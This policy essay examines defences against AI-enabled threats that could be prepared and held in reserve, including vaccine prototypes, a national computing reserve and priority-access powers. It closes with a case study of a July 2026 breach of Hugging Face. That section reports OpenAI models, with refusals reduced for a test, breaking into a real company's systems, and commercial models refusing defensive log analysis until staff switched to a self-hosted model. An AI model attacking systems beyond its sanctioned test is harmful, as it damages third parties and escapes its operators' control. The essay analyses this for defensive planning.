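# Defences against AI-enabled threats that could be prepared in advance and held in reserve

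## What it means to keep a defence on the shelf

Artificial intelligence can help people write attack software, forge voices and video, and design dangerous pathogens, and the most capable systems may act against their operators' wishes. A countermeasure is anything that prevents, detects, limits or repairs the harm from a particular threat of this kind, whether it is a tool, a law, a plan or a resource. Governments and companies usually build countermeasures after a threat has done some damage, when time is short, but they can do some of the work earlier.

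A shelf-ready countermeasure has been built or drafted and tested in advance, is not yet in use, and can be put into use faster than one started from scratch. Candidates against AI-enabled threats include reserved computing power, detectors that need only some further training, draft licensing laws, legal powers to shut a system down, and standing incident plans. Activation is the step from reserve to use, including any adaptation, approval and staffing the countermeasure still needs. A trigger is an event or finding, specified in advance, that permits or requires activation. A shelved countermeasure's useful life is how long it remains worth activating. A refresh updates and retests it to fit the current threat.

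Using a defence shows its operators where it needs updating. The operators of a spam filter see every day what gets past it and correct it, while the owners of a detector held in reserve learn that it is out of date only if they test it.

A shelf-ready countermeasure differs from a stockpile of finished goods in how much work remains when it is needed. The Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's store of emergency medical supplies, can hold respirators for years and then hand them out unchanged, so activating it mostly means transporting them. Somebody usually still has to finish a shelf-ready countermeasure, for example by fitting the vaccine to the new virus or getting the bill through the legislature.

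A written recommendation does not count as a defence on the shelf. A recommendation such as "Congress should create an emergency licensing power" leaves the drafting, the legal review and the hiring undone. A drafted bill comes closer if lawyers have checked it against existing statutes and officials have tried it out in an exercise.

### The model from medicine

Vaccine research has the most developed version of the idea. About 120 viruses are known to cause human disease, and the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) considers it infeasible to study all of them fully and make countermeasures for each. NIAID's *Pandemic Preparedness Research Approach* therefore proposes studying representative viruses. Researchers pick a virus that is similar in structure and function to the rest of its family, work out how it infects cells and how the immune system responds, build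 laboratory tests and animal models, and take candidate vaccines as far as Phase I/IIa trials, which are small early trials of safety and immune response. When an unknown virus from the same family starts to infect people, they adapt this work to the new virus.

*Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of vaccine preparation. The first is developing a platform, a delivery mechanism that stays nearly identical from one vaccine to the next, such as messenger RNA or a harmless carrier virus. The second is studying a prototype pathogen to learn which part of the virus to show the immune system, and in what shape.

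COVID-19 is the best case for preparing defences in advance. Before the pandemic, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had found two small changes that hold the spike protein of MERS and related coronaviruses in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. Moderna, BioNTech (Pfizer's partner), Novavax and Johnson & Johnson all used the same changes in their COVID-19 vaccines. Safety data from an early human trial of a MERS vaccine also let the Oxford-AstraZeneca team start large trials quickly. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a public-private partnership that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, had put over $140 million into MERS vaccines. *Preparing for the next "Disease X"*, by Mooney, an advocacy manager at CEPI, reports that CEPI began work on COVID-19 candidates within two weeks of the publication of the genome, when the world had 141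 confirmed cases. It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the head start, since Monrad and colleagues also credit unprecedented investment and the large number of infections.

CEPI has since turned the approach into what it calls vaccine libraries. *Initiation of a coronavirus vaccine library* (2026) describes these as collections of antigen designs and vaccine test data for several virus families. They support CEPI's 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. Working by family keeps the scale manageable, since Mooney counts 25 virus families known to infect humans and more than 1.6 million undiscovered species within them. When the US network for prototype-pathogen research launched, Fierce Biotech's *NIH establishes pandemic preparedness network, announces $100M yearly funding* put its planned cost at up to $100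 million a year.

The comparison with AI may fail here. The list of twenty-five families is short and will be much the same in ten years. Members of a family resemble each other because they share ancestors, so a lesson about one has a fair chance of holding for the next. Nobody has a comparable list of AI-enabled threats. Two forged videos may serve the same purpose but share no trace that a detector could use, and a human attacker who learns of a defence can try to get round it. The pace also differs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their co-authors at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, put the doubling time of AI's cyber capabilities at roughly five months.

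Even in medicine, studying one virus does not always help against others in its family. NIAID judges Zika a poor prototype for the other flaviviruses and studies it only as a threat in its own right. If part of the medical model applies to AI, it is more likely to be the platform than the prototype, because trained staff, signed contracts and a working test rig keep much of their value whatever the attack.

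### Preparation as an option

A shelved countermeasure can be treated as a real option. *Real options theory in strategic management*, by Trigeorgis and Reuer, defines an option as a right, without an obligation, to take a specified action in future at a specified cost. The option is "real" when the action concerns a factory, a technology or a programme instead of a share. For a shelved countermeasure, the price of the option is the cost of building and maintaining it, and the cost of exercising the option is the cost of activation. If the threat never comes, the owner loses only the price of the option.

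Not every staged project has this structure. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, attributes three conditions for it to an earlier paper by Adner and Levinthal: a credible right, a bounded loss, and a meaningful decision still to take later. A countermeasure can fail any of them. A shutdown tool that no official has legal authority to use confers no right. A programme that nobody can cancel has no bounded loss. A law that comes into force on a fixed date whatever happens leaves no decision to take later.

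Tewari condensed that list from *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004), which focuses mainly on abandonment. Adner and Levinthal argue that splitting one large payment into many small ones gives no flexibility unless the payer can actually stop, and that organisations are bad at stopping. A failed trial never proves that a project could not succeed with more time or in another market. Managers whose careers depend on one project see more promise in it than executives who oversee twenty. Staff at one technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for termination but kept reprieving. Adner and Levinthal recommend setting rigid deadlines, milestones and a narrow purpose at the outset, though they admit that a firm that sticks to its stopping rule will throw away some useful discoveries.

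In one respect, a shelved countermeasure fits their theory better than most corporate research does. The threat's arrival depends little on what the countermeasure's owner does, so the owner really can wait and see. In another respect it fits worse. The holder of a financial option can check its market value every day, but an unused detector has no market price, so its owner has to pay for tests to find out what it is worth.

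Tewari's own contribution is to separate waiting from preparing. The model concerns a firm deciding whether to adopt AI, and it has two dates. At the second date the firm sees how good the technology has become, *M*, and adopts only if that pays. With *k* for the firm's own capability, *A* for the size of the use and *I* for the cost of adoption that it cannot recover, the payoff is

h(k, M) = max(A·k·M − I, 0).

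A firm that simply waits keeps the capability it has. A firm that runs a pilot first pays *p* and raises its capability by *ℓ*. The pilot beats waiting exactly when

p ≤ δ · E[h(k + ℓ, M) − h(k, M)],

where δ discounts the future and E is the average over possible values of *M*. A pilot earns its cost only through what it adds to the later decision. A polished demonstration that teaches nothing transferable has an *ℓ* near zero and is worth almost nothing, however busy it kept everyone.

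Full deployment at the first date is the third option, and its value depends on how much of later progress the installed system can absorb. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, that share is 20%, and the pilot is worth 0.117 in the model's units, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the share rises to 80%, full deployment has the highest value, at 0.358.

Applied to defences, the model implies spending on whatever will still be useful if the threat changes, and building the rest so that parts can be swapped. It should not be relied on for more than that. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI companies and chose the numbers for illustration, and the model includes no adversary. It also omits the cost of staying ready, which is a large part of the cost of holding a defence in reserve. Tewari notes that including this cost would create cases in which doing nothing is best.

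### What ageing does to the value

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on useful life. Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of arriving in any year. A fresh countermeasure would avert $1 billion of loss, over and above what an improvised defence would manage. One refresh costs $20 million. Suppose also that the value decays exponentially, halving every *h* years, so that after *t* years the countermeasure would avert $1 billion × 2^(−t/h). Multiplying by the yearly chance and adding up over all future time gives the worth of one version:

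yearly chance × loss averted × (h ÷ ln 2).

The last factor is equivalent to a number of years at original effectiveness. A countermeasure with a five-year half-life delivers as much over its whole decline as it would in 7.2 years without any decline.

| Half-life | Equivalent fresh years | Worth of one version | After paying for one refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 7.2 | $721 million | $701 million |
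| Six months | 0.72 | $72 million | $52 million |
| One month | 0.12 | $12 million | −$8 million |

If the countermeasure has a half-life of one month, refreshing it costs more than the losses it averts. With these figures, the break-even half-life is about seven weeks. Refreshing more often would not help, because even a countermeasure that never lost effectiveness would avert only $100 million in losses a year on average, and five refreshes a year would cost that much.

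The calculation has no discounting, assumes a low and constant chance that the threat strikes, and leaves out running costs such as storage and staff. These simplifications all overstate the value of the long-lived version most. If the threat can strike only once, the five-year figure drops from $721 million to about $420 million, while the one-month figure barely changes. The ranking of the three stays the same. The calculation also assumes smooth decay, which is doubtful for some countermeasures. A drafted statute, for example, may stay fully useful for two years and then become nearly useless on the day a court strikes down the power it relies on.

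### Preparing to regulate before regulating

The broadest case for preparing in this way comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments hold back from heavy regulation of AI for now and build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years, and that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight sooner or later, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

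A government that waits for certainty will act late and probably clumsily, given the fourth assumption, but one that writes detailed rules today will probably write the wrong ones, given the second. So Winter and Bullock recommend measures that help in many futures: duties on AI companies to report to government, protection for whistleblowers, testing of models by public bodies, better security for model weights, and faster hiring. Most of their measures would operate from the first day, so they are not strictly shelf-ready. The two that are shelf-ready are a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in during an emergency, and the conditional rule that takes effect only when a specified trigger occurs.

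The "radical" part is the budget. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even a 5% chance of some good effect on the most important invention in history would repay the money many times over. This is a reason to spend far more than governments do now, but not a way to choose between a law that lasts five years and a detector that lasts a month. The argument replaces the $1 billion in the illustration with an enormous number, and at $1 trillion even the one-month countermeasure would be worth $12 billion. But the figure should be the loss that the particular measure would avert, and "some positive impact" on a vast problem can still be small.

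Libertarian critics fear that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously. They answer that elected bodies must supervise the regulators, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their list because a government could turn them against its opponents. Their answer works reasonably well for reporting duties but leaves open what to do about coercive powers, which are among the things a planner would most want ready in advance. Bullock (2026) concedes that the strategy does not go far enough for people who want strict rules at once, though it should still look better to them than the status quo.

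IFP offers a more frugal standard. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to slow, or "pace", the automation of AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, answered with 23 recommendations that they call low-regret. To qualify, a measure had to pass five tests:

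1. It targets only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not set up a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

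Fist and colleagues disagree with Winter and Bullock on the third test. Winter and Bullock accept a 95% chance of waste, while Fist and colleagues want the measure to be cheap or useful even if the danger never appears. A shelf-ready countermeasure can meet that standard if it costs little to maintain or has an everyday use. The first test needs rewording for threats that do not come from AI development, such as a forger using an old model. None of the five tests covers ageing, so a measure could pass them all and still be useless within weeks.

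### Deploying now or holding in reserve

Some defences should not be held in reserve. Software patches are one example, because a flaw remains open to attack until the patch is applied. Fist and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that Chinese models and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) trailed the frontier by about eight months. On that basis, they expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy AI with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year. They propose using AI immediately to find and patch flaws in widely used software before attackers find them.

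The same invented numbers give a rough rule for when to deploy a countermeasure instead of holding it in reserve. If the countermeasure with a six-month half-life is refreshed once a year, it averts $54 million of loss on average over that year, or $34 million after subtracting the cost of the refresh. If it is kept in use and constantly up to date, it averts $100 million, minus the cost of using it. Deployment is therefore better as long as that cost, including the burden on everyone who is not an attacker, stays below about $66 million a year. Patching easily meets this condition. Compulsory licences for AI developers, or an order to switch off a data centre, would impose large costs in every year without an emergency, which makes them natural candidates for holding in reserve. Countermeasures whose target does not exist yet, such as a vaccine against an unknown virus, are also natural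 candidates.

The calculation probably understates the case for deployment, since it leaves out the time activation takes and any learning from use. Tewari treats learning from full operation as a separate gain from learning in a pilot, and learning from full operation could be the larger gain for a defence that faces live attackers.

The other objection is that a shelf can give false assurance, and a 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is an example. The World Health Organization received its first alert about an unknown illness with high mortality there on 5 May and declared an international emergency on 17 May, as Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak* (2026) recounts. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus. The shelf appeared to be stocked, but the licensed vaccines were for Ebola virus, which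 is a different species. NIAID even uses Ebola virus as an example of a pathogen that is both a priority and a prototype. WHO's vaccine advisers did not recommend the existing vaccine, Ervebo, outside controlled research, and no Bundibugyo candidate was available in a form fit for human trials, according to *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks progress on the mission. Health officials had met the same gap in 2022, when Sudan virus, another relative, broke out in Uganda, as Wellcome's *2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) points out.

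Earlier preparation did help. The new candidates used platforms already proven in other licensed vaccines, and Oxford's was ready for human trials within weeks. But on day 100, CEPI's *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026) reported two candidates in Phase 1 trials and no vaccine ready for use. CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, explained in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* that this was mainly because the world was still not well enough prepared for most potential outbreaks, and the 100-day target depends on a head start. The useful record for anyone relying on a stored countermeasure therefore covers only which threats it has been tested against, how recently, and how long the whole activation took.

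Upkeep can also lapse while the plan remains published. In February 2026, *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* (Kozlov, 2026) reported that NIAID, the institute behind the prototype-pathogen plan, had been told to remove those references from its web pages. According to a summary in AONL's *NIAID staffers told to remove pandemic preparedness info from website*, employees said the institute would give the subject lower priority. The institute had promised its research network up to $100 million a year, but only while funds were available.

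## Reserved computing power: the National Strategic Computing Reserve

Many defences against AI-enabled threats need compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Defenders could use a reserve of compute against whichever threat arrived. The United States has improvised emergency computing once, and officials have since written a plan for a permanent version.

In March 2020, US agencies, companies and universities set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give researchers working on the virus access to supercomputers. They had a working procedure within a week, partly because they borrowed the system that the National Science Foundation (NSF) already used to review proposals. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that, as of October 2021, the Consortium had 43 members and more than 600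 petaflops of computing power, where one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. By then, its reviewers had considered more than 180 proposals, and over 100 projects were running or complete. The projects included work on possible drugs, simulations of air flow and models of hospital use (Cohen and Patel, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, 2024).

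These figures measure the Consortium's activity, and nobody has shown how much sooner a treatment arrived because of it. Officials from NSF and the Department of Energy, two of the Consortium's main government participants, also helped write the report, but the report openly describes what slowed the Consortium down.

The organisers had negotiated no agreements in advance. The National Science and Technology Council thought earlier contact with the health agencies and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would have made the Consortium more useful for patient care and epidemiology. The Consortium also had no framework for proprietary work, so the machines ran only research that scientists could publish openly, which limited private work on treatments. Staff took on heavy extra workloads, and pandemic projects on the machines delayed other research.

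### The 2021 blueprint

The proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve would be a standing version of the Consortium that could serve in any national emergency. One of its models is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines carry ordinary passengers until the military calls on their aircraft.

Government laboratories, universities, non-profits and companies would contribute software, data and expertise as well as machines. Whenever a federally funded provider installed a new system, the government might pay for some extra capacity. The provider would use that capacity for its own work in normal times, and in exchange would hand over a much larger share of the whole system during an emergency.

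Researchers working on the crisis would apply to use the reserve with proposals stating how ready they were to start, what effect they expected, which resources they needed, and how they would make their results, data and code public.

A programme office would recruit providers, sign agreements with them and keep staff ready to review proposals and help users get started. It would also draft the criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve. A separate federal body would approve activation, and the office could ask it to activate the reserve in a crisis that met none of the criteria. The office would run at least one exercise a year, partly so that computer operators and disaster managers could get to know each other. An advisory board would review the arrangement periodically.

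Some of this would need to change for AI threats. A team that has just found a flaw in hospital software should not publish its working code before hospitals have installed the patch. The National Science and Technology Council listed cybersecurity among the important uses that the Consortium's open-research model could not serve. Competitive proposals suit research that lasts for months, but responding to a cyberattack would require jobs that officials had approved in advance.

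Only seven organisations and individuals answered the government's request for ideas. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sells supercomputers, argued that a provider should not be free to opt out once its machines had been matched to a need. It also warned that the crisis might disrupt the machines in the reserve. This risk is greater in a cyberattack than in a pandemic, because the attacker may target the data centre.

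The estimated cost is $2 million a year for the programme office, $2 million a year for a software platform linking the providers' machines, and an additional 20% of what an agency already invests in computing each year. For an agency that invests $500 million a year, the last item comes to $100 million, or 25 times the cost of the office and platform together. The office and platform should also last longer than the chips.

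### What exists so far

The government has set up a pilot office. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on networking and information technology, runs the office's web page. The page lists the Department of Defense, the Army, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and NSF among the office's members. The stated goals include "pre-positioned resources and pre-approved access protocols". The page lists two activities, a discussion exercise in 2024 and a workshop in March 2025.

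There is no public evidence that the office has bought chips, signed up a provider or adopted rules for activation. In December 2024 Cohen and Patel described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". The SCI Institute at the University of Utah, on its page about the 2025 workshop, still used the future tense for what the reserve would provide. According to *Enhancing national security and resilience through computational decision support* (Parashar, Arthur and colleagues, 2025), the workshop dealt with computational methods for making high-stakes decisions, which is useful research but does not set aside any computing power for emergencies.

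The exercise is the best evidence of what activating the reserve would take. On 21 August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government, worked through two scenarios: a natural gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They could not settle how large a crisis should be to trigger the reserve. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies open at the time, and nobody thought the reserve should activate for all of them. No one had decided whether the reserve should mainly support research or also help with operations such as planning evacuation routes.

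The participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly with enough attention. Legal authority was harder because, even during a crisis, an agency may need months to get permission to share its machines or data, and sometimes needs a new law or an order from the president. That delay would cancel most of the benefit of having chips ready, and removing it takes lawyers' time and almost no hardware.

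Neither scenario involved AI. The list of participating organisations includes no cloud company, no cybersecurity agency and nobody from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models. The organisers deliberately left industry for a later round, but this means that the people who would run an AI defence have not yet rehearsed with those who hold the computers.

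### What an AI defence would run

The most likely uses of the reserve are testing a suspect model, finding and patching software flaws, and retraining detectors. These jobs need very different amounts of compute.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes fairly few chips. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that could give the president rapid assessments in an AI emergency. It cites an estimate that a cluster for such tests would need 128 to 512 advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train its Llama 3.1 405B model.

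That range looks reasonable on a rough check. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 chips, and 512 chips could hold 39 copies. The actual number would be lower because running a model also takes working memory, but 512 chips could still run many tests in parallel.

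Security is difficult because some tests require the model's weights, the trained parameters that define it, which a foreign government might try to steal, and other tests use secrets such as nuclear weapons data. The Federation of American Scientists memo therefore calls for a core site with no outside network connection, built to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and a pool of Energy Department machines for less sensitive work. It also suggests asking the reserve's pilot office about extra capacity in a crisis.

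The reserve would cost an estimated $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with a CAISI budget of $10 million in mid-2025. These figures are rough, because one fellow wrote the memo during a part-time programme, but the timetable is still informative. Construction of the secure site would begin only 12 to 18 months after the project starts. A government can rent chips in a week, but it would have to build the site because, according to the memo, neither existing data centres nor AI companies are secure enough.

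Finding and patching software flaws could use far more chips. Thousands of copies of a model can search different programs at once, and adding copies covers more code until human reviewers cannot keep up. The work is also easy to split between sites. Besides chips, it requires access to a capable model that will not refuse defensive security work.

Retraining a detector for forged voices or malicious files usually takes far less computing power, because these detectors are much smaller than frontier models. A few servers may be enough. Examples of the new attack to train on will probably be harder to get than chips.

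So a large surge of compute is mainly a defence against software attacks. A reserve of a few hundred chips would provide much of the compute needed for the other two jobs.

### Priority access and the powers behind it

The closest thing to an official US policy on emergency AI compute is one clause in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy, directs the Department of Defense to make agreements with cloud providers and other operators that "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The stated purpose is readiness for "a significant conflict", so the clause might not cover an AI incident in peacetime.

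Since then the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has bought and planned a great deal of computing. In its January 2026 AI strategy, it ordered a substantial expansion of computing, from data centres to units in the field. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a detailed summary by a law firm, lists deadlines for data sharing, hiring and the delivery of new models, but no term on emergency priority. In May 2026 the department reached agreements with eight companies for classified work, as DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports. Oracle announced that under its own agreement it would supply infrastructure for running AI on classified networks.

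In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for "adequate access to advanced computing resources", including high-security AI facilities and a test range, if Congress provides the money. It also told agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which the military depends. This protects access to systems already in use but does not provide a right to extra chips. The order most directly relevant to a reserve may be the one that gave officials 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts, much like the reserve corps that Winter and Bullock recommend.

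Congress has not visibly filled the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a requirement to consider energy use when planning data centres on military bases. The Institute for Law & AI highlights the same act's steering committee on advanced AI and its framework for assessing models. In the drafts for the following year, it highlights weapons policy, procurement and adversaries' capabilities.

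No priority agreement of the kind the Action Plan called for has become public, though one may exist, since such contracts are often confidential. If none exists, the successor to the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract would be a convenient place for one. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon is preparing this new contract and wants to go beyond the four largest providers. A priority clause is much easier to get from a company while it is competing for a contract than after it has won.

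The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president require companies, without prior agreement, to accept certain contracts and perform them ahead of other customers' orders. This power covers services as well as goods, and the act's definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The act also protects companies from damages claims when obeying an order keeps them from fulfilling other customers' orders. Participants in the 2024 exercise named the act among the authorities that might help after a volcanic eruption.

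The act is incomplete as a countermeasure to hold in reserve. Somebody still has to decide how many chips to demand, from whom, at what security level and for which jobs. Congress must also renew most of the act's powers periodically. Using the act against AI companies has become contentious, and *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes one dispute, over the military's use of Anthropic's models. A company that has been through such a dispute may see an order for its chips as a continuation of it, which is a reason to agree the terms in advance. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that the White House review this act and others for gaps before an AI emergency.

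Britain and the European Union have partial equivalents. The UK AI Security Institute has priority access to public research computing, which helps with testing models. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can requisition property in an emergency, through regulations that lapse within 30 days. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which co-owns European supercomputers, offers special access for emergencies and strategic projects. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 allows priority orders in a semiconductor crisis, but those orders go to chip factories and would produce nothing usable for months. None of these is a rehearsed procedure for moving a large amount of compute to an AI defence within days.

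### Idle chips, shared chips and contracts

A government can hold compute in reserve in three ways. It can own chips and leave them idle, own chips that do other work until an emergency, or pay providers for a claim on whatever they are running at the time. The choice depends largely on how fast chips age. Nvidia's published figures for three generations give an idea:

| Chip | Announced | Teraflops (16-bit) | Power (watts) | Teraflops per watt |
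|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 700 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

A teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop. In four years the output of one chip rose about sevenfold, so an idle chip's computing power relative to the newest chip halved roughly every 17 months. This overstates how quickly chips age, because the newer ones also use more electricity and cost more. Output per watt, which matters more at a site with a fixed power supply, rose 2.9-fold, so the halving time by that measure was about 31 months. Nvidia launched another generation, Rubin, in January 2026.

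Chips therefore become outdated more slowly than a tool whose target changes every few weeks. An old chip can also still run everything it ran when it was new, so a detector that fitted on an A100 in 2020 fits on it today. Old chips are less suitable for frontier models, which have grown along with the hardware.

Most of the remaining questions depend on price. In January 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) raised the price of a reserved server with eight Nvidia H200 chips from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, which is about $5 an hour per chip. Suppose that a chip costs $50,000 to buy and install and lasts four years, and that the government wants 10,000 of them for a 30-day emergency with a 10% chance of happening in any year. The $50,000 and the figures for the emergency are round assumptions.

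Idle chips would cost $500 million, or $125 million a year before electricity, buildings and staff. Renting the same number for 30 days would cost $36 million, which averages $3.6 million a year. If providers wanted a retainer of 5% of the normal rental price to guarantee priority, it would add about $22 million a year. The contract would then cost roughly $26 million a year, about a fifth as much as the idle chips, and the provider would replace the hardware at its own expense.

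Shared chips can be cheaper still. If everyday work is worth nine-tenths of what the chips cost, the net price of the reserve is $12.5 million a year plus the cost of interrupting that work. The 20% supplement in the 2021 blueprint follows this logic, which holds only if the agency needs the extra machines. Daily use also reveals broken parts and keeps the operators in practice. The drawback is that an emergency stops other people's research, as the Consortium's experience shows.

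Of these options, a contractual claim holds its value longest, provided that it covers a share of a provider's newest chips, such as 1%, which is renewed with every purchase the provider makes. A right to 10,000 H100s would lose value as fast as the chips do. AWS and Nvidia plan to deploy two million GPUs, including 100,000 for federal "AI factories" (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). One per cent of two million is 20,000, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

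Contracts do become less reliable over time in other ways. Staff who know the procedure leave, security approvals expire, and software that ran on last year's system may fail on this year's. A yearly drill that moves a real job onto the provider's machines would catch most of these problems. At $5 per chip-hour, a one-day test on 1,000 chips would cost $120,000.

The exception is the secure cluster for testing dangerous models, which the government should own because no provider can offer the same security. Its 512 chips would cost about $26 million at $50,000 each, between 9% and 17% of the memo's set-up estimate. Replacing all of them every four years as they age would cost $6.4 million a year, at most a tenth of the running costs. The chips could also stay in use, since evaluators always have new models to test.

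### Whether the market is enough

The prices above support much of the argument that a government needs no reserve because cloud companies already rent out chips by the hour. For small jobs such as retraining a detector, an account with a cloud provider and an approved budget will probably be enough. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said in its response to the National Science and Technology Council that the reserve should concentrate on computing that users could not get otherwise.

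The objection is weaker for large jobs. The Action Plan, in the AGORA copy, notes that a company seeking large-scale compute must often sign a long-term contract with one of the biggest cloud providers. Chips under such contracts are already committed to other customers, so offering a higher price for a month does not necessarily free them. An AI emergency would make the shortage worse. Banks, hospitals and security firms would all need chips in the same week to find and fix flaws in their own systems if a new model let criminals break into common business software.

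An agency that has the money may still spend months getting authority to act. A government that relies on the market also needs someone who can sign the order, a provider with the right security approvals, and a list of the jobs to run first. The blueprint's estimated cost for the office that would arrange this is $2 million a year, enough to rent 10,000 chips for 40 hours at $5 per chip-hour.

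## AI models for cyber defenders: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A defender with enough chips still needs a capable AI model that will do security work. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its staff first used commercial models to investigate, but those models would not do much of the work, so the staff finished it with a model they ran themselves.

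### The incident from the defenders' side

The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. An autonomous AI system carried it out, though nobody at Hugging Face knew whose it was. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a pattern across several alerts exposed the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. They announced the breach on 16 July in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reports access to some internal datasets and service credentials but no sign of tampering with the public models.

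Staff had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys, to learn what the intruder had done. They first sent this material to frontier models through the developers' paid services. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because attack logs are full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The disclosure did not name the models, but Forlini reports that Hugging Face's later post-mortem identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

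The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Software agents built on GLM-5.2 read the whole log. They reconstructed the timeline, extracted traces that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's post-mortem of 27 July, covers both the investigation and the attack.

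This took hours, and Hugging Face estimates that it would usually have taken days. No human team did the same work for comparison, but the estimate is plausible. At one minute per event, 17,000 events would take ten analysts about 28 hours each, or three and a half working days. The disclosure does not include the time lost to blocked requests, so the delay caused by being unprepared is unknown. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, which gives it a commercial reason to favour the lesson of this incident.

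On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work for the test, so they were not held back by the kind of restriction that had stopped the defenders.

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement as the work of an unknown attacker, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July, without knowing that its own models had caused it. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies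 were investigating the same incident.

### What could have been ready

Verified access would have been the simplest preparation. A model developer checks in advance who a security team is and what it does, then relaxes the safeguards on its account. This vetting is easier to do before an attack than over a weekend with an intruder already in the network. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had such schemes when the attack began, but Hugging Face joined OpenAI's only after the incident.

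Defenders can also lose access to somebody else's model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Lawfare analysis published in October dates the restoration to 1 July, eight days before the attack on Hugging Face. For more than two weeks, a security team whose emergency plan depended on either model would have been unable to carry it out.

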